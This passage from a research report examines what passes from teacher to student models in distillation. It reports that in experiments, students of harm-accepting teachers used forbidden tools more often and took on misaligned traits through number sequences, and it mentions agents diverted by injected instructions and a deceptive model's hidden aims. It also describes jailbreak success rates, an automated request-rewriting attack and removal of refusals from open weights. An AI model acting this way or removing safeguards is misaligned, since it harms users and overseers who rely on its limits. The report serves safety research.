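They paired seven teachers, six of them distilled from R1, with six small instruction-tuned students. The next table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 test prompts, for five of the students and three of the R1-distilled teachers.

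| Student | Before | Teacher: Qwen 1.5B | Teacher: Qwen 7B | Teacher: Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 48.1 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 11.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.1 | 26.4 | 21.9 | 26.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 35.4 | 22.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| Llama 1B | 18.7 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 11.0 |

Most students became safer, some much safer, but the results depended on which student was paired with which teacher. Llama 1B got slightly worse with two of the teachers. The sixth student, Gemma 1B, ended at 18.2% with the smallest of these teachers and 41.0% with the largest. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts but did not reliably produce safer students. A developer therefore can't assume that a well-behaved teacher will produce a well-behaved student, and has to test the student.

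Copying refusals from a weak teacher also made the student less capable. Qwen 14B lost between 48% and 57% of its general ability when it trained on the safety reasoning of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. It solved 44% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K after learning from that teacher, compared with 77% after learning from Llama 8B.

The copied refusals held up against some jailbreaks. The team used an automated attack in which another model rewrites a harmful request for up to eight rounds, until the target complies. The attack's success rate against Qwen 7B fell from 68% before the safety training to 18% after it. Against Llama 1B, it fell only from 88% to 68%.

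Students that had learned to refuse still gave unsafe answers some of the time. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the student would have written before training, as measured by its token probabilities and internal activations. The researchers infer that the old behaviour persists after training. Picking the answer least like the original model's from each set of eight cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, but somewhat reduced general ability.

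That result fits their explanation but does not prove it. Safe answers in this experiment include reasoning about policy, which the original student rarely wrote. They would therefore look less like the original student's answers than unsafe ones would, wherever the unsafe ones came from.

### Can a student copy refusals without copying too many?

A teacher that refuses too readily could also pass that on to its student. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case, a teacher made by adding the refusal direction to the student's own activations at every token. This teacher refused between 97% and 100% of 805 harmless requests. One version would not say who Larry Page is, and another called cleaning a showerhead unsafe.

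The team used on-policy distillation and restricted what the student could learn in two ways. The student practised on only 100 prompts, all of them harmful, and the loss covered only 50 tokens out of the whole vocabulary. To choose the tokens, the team compared the teacher's probabilities with the original model's and took those that the refusal direction raised most consistently, such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". With S as this set of tokens, p as the student's probability and q as the teacher's, the loss at each position is:

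loss = Σ_{a∈S} p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

This loss is the reverse KL divergence used in ordinary on-policy distillation, with all the other tokens left out of the sum. It therefore does not directly train the student on the tokens it needs for mathematics or code.

The students refused between 1.2% and 4.0% of the harmless requests, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% for the original models. The refusal rate hardly changed for the two Llama students and roughly doubled for the two Qwen students. The average attack success rate over seven safety tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama-3-8B. General ability stayed within a point of the original model's for all four students.

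Since the teacher refused almost everything, it could not have taught the student which requests are harmful. The student must have learned that from its own earlier training, and distillation made it refuse harmful requests more firmly. Li and colleagues note that their method needs a model that can already refuse. The method also needs access to the teacher's activations and probabilities, so developers can use it to strengthen their own models but not to copy the refusals of Claude or GPT through an API.

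The method can also weaken refusals. When the team chose the 50 tokens from the original Llama-3-8B's answers instead of the teacher's, most were paragraph breaks. Training on them raised the attack success rate on one test from 1% to 75%, because the student learned to insert blank lines where it should have refused.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The public debate concerns large commercial models, and the best-known tests of their safeguards come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions designed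 to divert them from the user's task.

In July 2026, a joint assessment by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that attack a software flaw) or from carrying out offensive operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. The assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber tasks. It does not compare refusals, because the institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full capability.

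CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results for another Chinese open-weight model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The 30 requests stated a malicious purpose openly, and CAISI suggests that the safeguards fail without such framing.

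None of these results shows that distillation weakened the safeguards. GLM-5.2 might show this pattern because it copied a teacher's refusals of plainly worded requests, or because Z.ai did its own refusal training only on such requests. Distinguishing the two would require training the same model with and without the teacher's outputs and comparing refusals. CAISI tests finished models and cannot tell from their answers how they were trained.

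Developers' choices could account for much of the gap. A company may spend little on refusal training, or may prefer a model that rarely turns users away. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from banned topics. If so, DeepSeek chose what its models should avoid and used Claude's outputs to teach them to avoid it.

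In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI ran the Chinese models from their downloaded weights and the American ones with their providers' external safeguards switched on. This comparison reflects what the public can get, but it does not isolate what the models themselves learned. External safeguards probably do not explain the whole DeepSeek result, though, because one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. If the American figure of 8% is a simple average over all four, gpt-oss cannot have answered more than 32% of the requests, still far below R1-0528's 94%. A developer can evidently release weights that resist a common jailbreak much better than R1-0528 did.

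### What it takes to keep refusals

Refusals survive best when the student could already refuse and its developer trains and tests for them. If a developer trains the student only on a rival's code and reasoning, and does nothing else, the student will probably refuse less than its teacher and perhaps less than it did before. Anthropic's warning applies to this second case, and would apply equally if the developer had permission to distill, because the student's weights change in the same way.

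One remedy is ordinary safety training after distillation. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, this raised the R1 students' accuracy at identifying risky content to 83.1% and their scores on the two measures of refusal to 66.9% and 65.9%. All three were higher than the undistilled models' scores.

A developer can also use the student's original version as a second teacher. Guo and colleagues tried this on models with much worse damage than distillation normally causes. They trained three models to write database queries and mixed 1,500 harmful examples into the training data, after which the models answered over 60% of harmful requests. To repair the models, they trained each one to match its original version on harmful prompts and its specialised version on database tasks. With the standard chat template throughout, the share of harmful requests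 answered fell to 2.4% for Llama-2-7B, 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.3% for Gemma-2-9B, close to the rates before the damage. Accuracy on the database task stayed the same or rose slightly. The repair worked less well when it used a different format from the harmful training.

This approach suits a company that distils a commercial model into an open-weight one, because the company has the original student's weights and can read its probabilities. The commercial teacher does not have to refuse anything. The company would still have to include harmless requests that only sound dangerous, check for excessive refusal, and test the student in several formats and on long tasks as well as single questions.

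Getting a distilled model to refuse seems to take little data compared with the distillation itself. SafeSteer used 100 harmful prompts, while Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax alone. So if a company runs its model only on its own servers, neglecting refusals is largely a choice. If it publishes the weights, users can remove the refusals, for instance by deleting the refusal direction. CAISI warns that users can remove refusals from open-weight models in general.

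## Do values and other traits carry over?

A student model can pick up a teacher's opinions, priorities and working habits from answers that express them. Traits can also pass through unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Content can influence any student, but subliminal learning through numbers is strong mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights, which rival companies' models rarely do. The limits are less clear for prose answers to technical questions, which recent experiments suggest can shift a student's values even when the student comes from another model family.

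### Opinions and habits in the answers

Distillation loss functions don't separate opinions from facts, so a student learns political answers the same way it learns mathematical ones. But its mix of opinions may differ from that of its training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using Pew Research Center survey questions whose majority answers differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on reworded versions of the questions and varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. The answers came from surveys instead of a teacher model, but a student learns from either in the same way.

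The models exaggerated the majority view in their training data. When most of the training answers matched those of Democrats, for example, the model gave Democrats' answers even more often than they appeared in the data. Its answers also shifted, though less, on questions the training had not covered. Having the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration but did not remove the lean toward the majority view. So if a teacher model usually takes one side, a student trained on its answers could take that side almost always.

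A developer can undo such a lean. Liu, Xu and colleagues did so from all 11 starting points they tried, using further ordinary training on a roughly balanced set of answers. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, was less effective, and for a model with an extreme lean it needed data in which the opposing side had a clear majority.

Students also copy how a teacher works. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained on records of Claude fixing software bugs. The student used the full range of Claude's actions but favoured some more heavily than Claude did. The paper suggests that copying Claude's procedure may help the student succeed, but the evidence is thin, since successful attempts shared 20.4% of Claude's patterns of tool use and failed ones shared 19.3%.

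A developer who dislikes a teacher's values can filter out the outputs that express them or have the teacher write something else. DeepSeek apparently did the latter when it asked Claude for censorship-safe answers about subjects such as dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic, which reported the requests, inferred their purpose and does not say how many of DeepSeek's more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude were requests of this kind. A student learns from what the teacher wrote under the developer's instructions, and that may differ a lot from what the teacher would have written without them.

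### Traits in unrelated data

Filtering can remove only the content that a person or program recognises. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a trait can reach a student through data without any recognisable trace of it, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, set out the design, which has five steps:

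1. Give a model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message), such as "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher produce unrelated material, such as continuations of a list of numbers, computer code or reasoning traces.
3. Filter out anything that refers to the trait. For numbers, this means discarding any reply that is not a plain list in the requested format.
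4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on what remains, without the system prompt. This is the student.
5. Train a control student on outputs from the same model without the trait, then ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

The students came to favour their teachers' favourite animals. They also picked up misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that a model's developers did not want. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a press summary in Japanese, students trained on a misaligned teacher's number sequences gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Nature Asia also reports, in English, that the researchers acknowledged that most of the traits they studied, such as favourite animals and trees, were simplistic.

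Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, ran similar experiments on open-weight models, in which teacher and student were copies of the same model. The table gives the percentage of the student's answers that showed the trait before and after it trained on its teacher's numbers.

| Model | Trait | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prefers owls | 1.1 | 30.7 |
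| Qwen2.5-7B | Prefers whales | 0.6 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prefers cats | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Misaligned answers | 0.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prefers owls | 1.0 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prefers whales | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Misaligned answers | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The animal results varied widely between runs. Llama's preference for owls had a standard deviation of 22.5 points, which is larger than the average. Qwen's rate of misaligned answers varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

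The September 2026 reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B but found limits to it. Qwen named Trump in about 0.06% of answers after control training, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher prompted to favour him. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than those for animals, and numbers transmitted preferences better than chess moves did. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers meant to promote them. The effect was weaker in Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral. The training also disrupted Qwen more generally. After training on the animal data, only about half its answers to the favourite-animal questions were valid, compared with 99% before.

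The way the student is trained can matter as much as the model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher prompted to love cats. A student that updated all its weights named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the figure reached 87% at the smallest setting. Penalties that discourage large changes to the weights also strengthened the transfer, although developers use them to limit side effects. Feng and colleagues suggest that such restrictions push the student towards simpler changes, and that a general liking for cats may be a simpler way to fit the data than many separate adjustments.

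Earlier researchers had concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA. The results of Feng and colleagues contradict this. Adding more distinct examples also strengthened transfer, and full fine-tuning could pass on the trait with orders of magnitude more data. A laboratory distilling its own models can generate as much data as it wants, so it has little reason to assume that full fine-tuning will prevent transfer.

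### How much of a teacher's change reaches the student

Transfer also depends on how far the teacher has moved from the original model. König and colleagues found that training on harmless answers from a weakened Qwen teacher made its student worse at refusing harmful requests. They then repeated the experiment with teachers weakened to different degrees and added Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the number of unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests. It omits the mildest setting, where the teachers had barely changed.

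| Strength of the alteration | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The paper summarises the effect with a transfer ratio, the student's increase divided by the teacher's. Qwen's ratio rose steadily from 0.32 at a strength of 0.10 to 0.61 at the strongest setting, where the calculation is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4). Llama's stayed near zero until its teacher was answering most harmful requests, then rose to 0.25 and 0.32. One Llama teacher gave 45 unsafe answers in 100, but its student looked almost normal, so a clean test of one student does not show that its teacher was safe.

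These figures may overstate how much of the transfer is specific to refusal. König and colleagues did not compare their alteration with a random one of the same size, which might have done some of the same damage. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate. A teacher with weakened refusals may also write fewer warnings into its harmless answers, so some of the influence would come from visible content.

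### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small gradient step (the basic update in training) towards a trait. If the student then takes a small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it cannot move away from the trait and will usually move towards it.

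The proof needs only a first-order approximation. Let L be the loss that the teacher's training lowers, so that its weights change by a small step d = −ε∇L. On some unrelated inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. The student still has the original weights, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by this same Jd. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

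s = ηJᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two steps is

d · s = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

Since d points in a direction that lowers L, s also lowers L or leaves it unchanged. The inputs do not have to relate to the trait, because both models' outputs depend on the same weights.

Suppose, for example, that a toy model has two weights, u and v. Its preference for owls is u + v, and the numbers it writes depend only on u. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights by 0.1, so its preference rises by 0.2. When a student with the same starting weights learns to copy the numbers, u rises by 0.1 and v doesn't change, so its preference rises by 0.1. But if a student from a different family has a preference of v − u, copying the same numbers lowers its preference by 0.1. Without a shared starting point, the same weight may affect each model differently, so the guarantee no longer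 holds.

The theorem gives the direction of the student's change but not its size. If the outputs hardly depend on the weights that changed, Jd is close to zero and little transfers. The theorem also covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands, and it assumes that the student sees the teacher's full outputs rather than filtered samples.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the argument holds over longer training. Their teacher was a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs that had no task. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

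In 78% of training steps, the change that helped the student match the spare outputs also pushed it towards recognising digits. This overlap was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but it added up over many steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from each step, digit recognition accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

Spare outputs on random inputs reveal a lot about a network's weights, but ordinary outputs may reveal much less. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Students copied only the teacher's digit outputs. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, picked up essentially none of the confusion. A simple, narrow network picked up about 41% of it, and wider ones picked up less. The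 quantum networks in the title picked up 95%. So starting from the same weights as the teacher doesn't guarantee strong transfer when the student is trained only on outputs for another task.

### What carries the signal

The theorem does not explain how a language model encodes a liking for owls in a list of numbers. One early proposal was token entanglement, in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens, including some numbers. A teacher that favors owls therefore writes those numbers more often, and when the student learns to write them too, the same link raises its probability of "owl". But Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer persisted when they trained students only on tokens without such links (recounted in Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*).

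Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would continue the same text differently. A teacher biased toward owls and one biased toward cats might predict the same number at all but a few positions in a list. Leaving those positions out of the training loss largely suppressed the transfer.

Results also differ on whether the signal lies in which numbers appear or in their order. Shuffling a teacher's numbers across its responses sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that order and context matter. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a different result with small models. They replaced each number with a randomly drawn one, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia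 models with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with 1 billion. Frequency seems to matter more in some models than in others.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network that scrambles the trait into numbers. Only a student that scrambles in the same way could recover the trait, which would explain why the two models must share starting weights and why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. The Pythia result fits this account poorly, because much of the signal there did not depend on the order of the numbers.

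A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations, such as the refusal direction, that changes the model's behaviour when researchers add it. Blank and colleagues computed one for each trait by comparing activations under a prompt such as "You love cats" with those under a neutral prompt. As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its activations moved in nearly the same direction as the vector. Resetting the student along the direction it had learned removed over half of the trait-related behaviour. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

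This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that preferences transferred more strongly for animals whose vectors had a stronger effect on the original model's preferences. Four of the vectors had no effect on the model, and the student did not acquire the preferences for those animals. A vector may also represent more than one animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students gain preferences for cities, animals and colours similar to the teacher's favourite, and that the preference for a similar option often increases more than the preference for the favourite itself. Testing only for the intended trait could therefore miss much of the change.

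Blank and colleagues also concluded that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser, a training method that scales each weight's updates separately. Tang and colleagues produced transfer without an adaptive optimiser by using a much higher learning rate, so the requirement probably depends on the training settings.

Liu, Dong and colleagues explain how the change builds up. For a prompt p and response r, they define a preference gap:

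G = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p)

The gap is positive when the trait prompt makes the response more likely. Because the teacher writes its responses under the trait prompt, its average gap equals the KL divergence between its response distributions with and without that prompt, which cannot be negative. Training on each response pushes the student slightly towards or away from the trait. The student drifts towards the trait once the accumulated pushes outweigh the noise.

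Their measurements support this. A single example's gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with its immediate effect on the student. But when they sorted examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated strongly (0.77 to 0.85) with its student's drift. This makes it hard to clean the data by looking for a few bad examples.

Limiting the drift during training worked better. Liu, Dong and colleagues added a penalty whenever the student moved too far in the trait's direction. In Qwen, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 29.5% to 6.4%, and the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In Llama, the penalty lowered accuracy by about four points in the animal tests. A developer can use this defence only against a trait it already suspects, because the developer must first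 measure that trait's direction.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the text, the steering vector describes what the student acquires, and drift describes how it accumulates.

### When teacher and student have different base models

Number sequences usually fail to carry a trait to a different model. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested every teacher-student pairing of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. To encourage transfer, they picked the quarter of each teacher's sequences with the highest preference gap, as measured by the student model. Students named the owl in 7% to 29% of answers, depending on the model, when the teacher was the same model, and in 0.8% to 2.1% when it was a different one. With a misaligned Qwen teacher, 45% of a Qwen student's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% for Llama and Gemma students.

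But a shared start isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students and counted those with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student. The table shows the share of such students and their median gain in the probability of naming the animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
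| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

These figures show that some transfer occurs, but they overstate the typical case because the medians exclude every student that failed to beat the controls. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that had damaged the student's ability to model language.

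On-policy distillation transferred traits between different models more easily, passing on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairings. Much of this transfer came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, even though the text contained none of those names. When Tang and colleagues dropped the names from the loss, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. A developer who buys only a rival's text doesn't receive those probabilities.

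Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so a company that distils Claude has to start from another model. A hidden preference is therefore unlikely to pass strongly to a rival's student model through data such as number sequences. The effect matters more when a laboratory trains one version of a model on another version's outputs, or when several developers build on the same open-weight model. Even within one laboratory, a small model can't have the same starting weights as a large one, so compressing a large model into a small one is probably less risky in this respect than training a model on the outputs of its own copy.

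### Values in ordinary task answers

But rivals usually collect explanations, code and reasoning rather than random numbers, and these give a teacher's values more ways to show. Blank and colleagues note that a steering vector can have some effects that are specific to one model and others that are common to many. Numbers seem to carry mainly the model-specific effects, while prose could carry both. Researchers have also found that poisoned data can survive filtering and affect students from other model families, but Feng and colleagues report that later work attributes this to faint hints of the preference in the data that people and AI judges can often spot.

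In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) directly tested whether ordinary task answers carry values over. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the team kept only the correct answers. Student models trained on these answers then played an agent in a business, choosing between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people.

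| Model | Avoided harm: harm-accepting version or its student | Avoided harm: harm-avoiding version or its student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 24.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (student) | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B (student) | 28.1% | 51.5% |

After training on correct answers to the same questions, the students differed from each other almost as much as their teachers did. Qwen2.5-7B is an older model related to the teacher, but Granite comes from IBM and shares no weights with it. Results were weaker with Mistral teachers, whose Granite-based students hardly differed. The students' refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, so the training seems to have passed on a way of weighing people against goals more than a general level of caution.

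Political and religious leanings can pass in a similar way. Liu, Xu and colleagues had pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, one on common sense, one on general knowledge and one on school mathematics. They then trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo students on the answers. The students leaned on average towards their own teacher's side for every trait, student model and test, including on opinion questions that the teachers' training had not covered. Among the traits, the effect was strongest for religion, and among the students, it was weakest in Qwen.

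There is similar evidence for agents. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) removed visible signs of unsafe behaviour from records of an agent's work, and the records still transferred the behaviour between model families. Tang and Yen also gave their students tool-using tasks in which the proper method kept failing. When a forbidden tool had a harmful-sounding name, students of the harm-accepting teacher used it more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher. The pattern was less clear when the name sounded harmless.

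Researchers had deliberately strengthened a trait in each of these teachers, and most of the comparisons are between students of teachers with opposite traits. Two commercial models probably differ less, and a developer who mixes answers from several teachers would dilute each one's influence. The experiments show that such transfer can happen between different companies' models, but nobody has measured how much of Claude's or GPT's values a rival's model has acquired this way.

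Attempts to remove the teacher's influence have been only partly effective. Tang and Yen had other models paraphrase the teachers' answers, but students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often in every combination they tried. Leaving out the divergence tokens, about 2% of the text, reduced the gap between the two Granite students by 59% and between the two Qwen students by 29%. Further training on safety preferences made the students more careful but left some of the teacher's influence in place. Afterwards, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 39% of the time, compared with 52% for the student of the unaltered teacher.

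## Do hidden capabilities, backdoors and vulnerabilities carry over?

A student can learn a teacher's values because they show, however faintly, in the teacher's answers. But ordinary answers hardly show a skill the teacher was trained to withhold, a planted behaviour that appears only after a trigger, or a weakness that only unusual prompts expose. Withheld skills and planted behaviours mostly don't transfer to students trained only on text, though both can transfer through the teacher's full output probabilities. Weaknesses to jailbreaks seem to transfer more easily, and plain mistakes probably transfer like anything else the teacher writes.

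### Skills the teacher withholds

A hidden capability is a skill that a model has but does not display, either because it learned to refuse or because later training suppressed the skill. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little further training on a related task brings the skill back. This is a problem for machine unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove a chosen skill, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, from a finished model.

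Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a suppressed skill survives distillation. They built two small models. The first, with 100 million parameters, was trained on equal amounts of English and Korean, and the team wanted to remove its Korean while keeping its English. The second, with 300 million parameters, could do all four arithmetic operations, and they wanted to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. They also trained "oracle" models of the same design without the unwanted material.

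They first tested an ideal case, training two models until their output probabilities almost exactly matched the oracle's. One was the original model, and the other started from random weights. When the team then trained all three on the unwanted material, the original model relearned the skill quickly, while the random-start student learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The original model's weights had still held the skill, although its outputs hadn't shown it.

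A real developer has no oracle to copy, so the main experiment used an imperfect teacher:

1. The team suppressed the unwanted skill in the original model, using three existing unlearning methods. The simplest lowers the loss L_keep − L_remove, which makes the model better at the skill to keep and worse at the other.
2. They distilled this suppressed teacher into a network of the same size with random starting weights, using its full probabilities. The data still included Korean text and multiplication problems, but the student learned only the teacher's deliberately poor predictions about them.
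3. They tried to restore the skill with up to 500 steps of further training at ten different learning rates, and counted the best result.

The suppression looked almost complete. With the best method, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell only from 88% to 80%. Further training still restored the skill quickly in the suppressed teacher. The distilled students relearned it much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as models that had never been trained on the material. One student did noticeably worse in arithmetic. Its teacher, suppressed by a different method, still got 7% of multiplication and division problems right, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had dropped to 62%.

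Distilling into a new network took as many training steps as the original pretraining. To lower the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model instead of starting afresh, then repaired it by distillation. The student's starting weights were

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_teacher + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the teacher's structure the damage removes. At α = 0 the student is simply the suppressed teacher. Higher values made the skill harder to restore but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires someone to label all of it.

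A compromise that used roughly 30% of the compute needed for retraining closed about half the gap between the suppressed model and the retrained one. In the comments on the team's post about the work, also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one researcher called this "brutally expensive". The team replied that laboratories already distil many of their models, so the added compute could be smaller.

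The damage-and-repair method worked less well when Lee and colleagues applied it to a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, using test questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model lost about five points on a general knowledge test, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects it undertrained the student, because it distilled on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the number used to pretrain Gemma.

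In output distillation, a student mostly does not learn what its teacher never shows. The team's post compares the teacher to someone who knows algebra but pretends not to, so their pupils learn none. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later essay by one of the team, treats the damage to the old weights as the essential condition, because otherwise the old structure stays in place. The essay also speculates that distilling a deceptive model into a fresh network might not transfer its hidden aims. The team was more cautious about this in the discussion under the earlier post, since it is unclear how such aims would develop in the first place.

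However, a company that distils a rival's model usually starts from an open-weight model trained on much of the same internet text as the teacher, and that model may have learned the same dangerous material. Distillation then adds little of what the teacher's outputs leave out, but it does not remove what the student has already learned. The loss of refusals could then make the student more likely to use a dangerous skill, even if it learned none of that skill from the teacher.

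### How withheld knowledge can leak

Even a well-filtered dataset can reveal withheld knowledge if the student sees the teacher's full probabilities. In an example from the team's post, a developer wants to keep a student from learning about one of a company's two data centres, so it deletes every sentence that mentions that centre. A harmless sentence about the other centre remains. At the point where that sentence gives the location, the teacher assigns a high probability to both places, and the student learns both. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports the same kind of leak in controlled experiments, where students learned facts the teacher had memorised even though researchers had left those facts out of the students' training data.

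Suppressing the skill in the teacher first is safer than filtering, but it can fail too. In another test by Lee's team, a small teacher had learned not to tell stories involving trees. Its student easily relearned to tell them, which would not have happened if the team had trained from scratch on filtered data. According to the post, such failures happen because a weakly suppressed teacher can still carry the information in its probabilities.

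A teacher may also have knowledge that nobody suppressed but the distillation prompts never ask about. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained Qwen and Gemma teachers on questions from two science benchmarks, then trained students on the teachers' answers to unrelated instructions or on lists of numbers the teachers generated. On GPQA, the harder benchmark, the students' average score rose from 26.3% to 31.1% after training on the answers and to 29.4% after training on the numbers. This is weak evidence, because the students started near the 25% expected from guessing among four options and the test has only 198 questions.

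The results on ARC-Challenge, a test of over a thousand school science questions, are harder to dismiss. A Qwen student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 50.0% before distillation. It scored 56.3% after training on number lists from a teacher trained on the benchmark, and 47.4% after training on lists from a teacher without that training. Subliminal learning through numbers usually requires the teacher and student to share starting weights, which was impossible here because the teacher had 1.7 billion parameters. However, both models come from the same family, and the Gemma students, which started with higher scores, hardly improved. Most settings were run only once.

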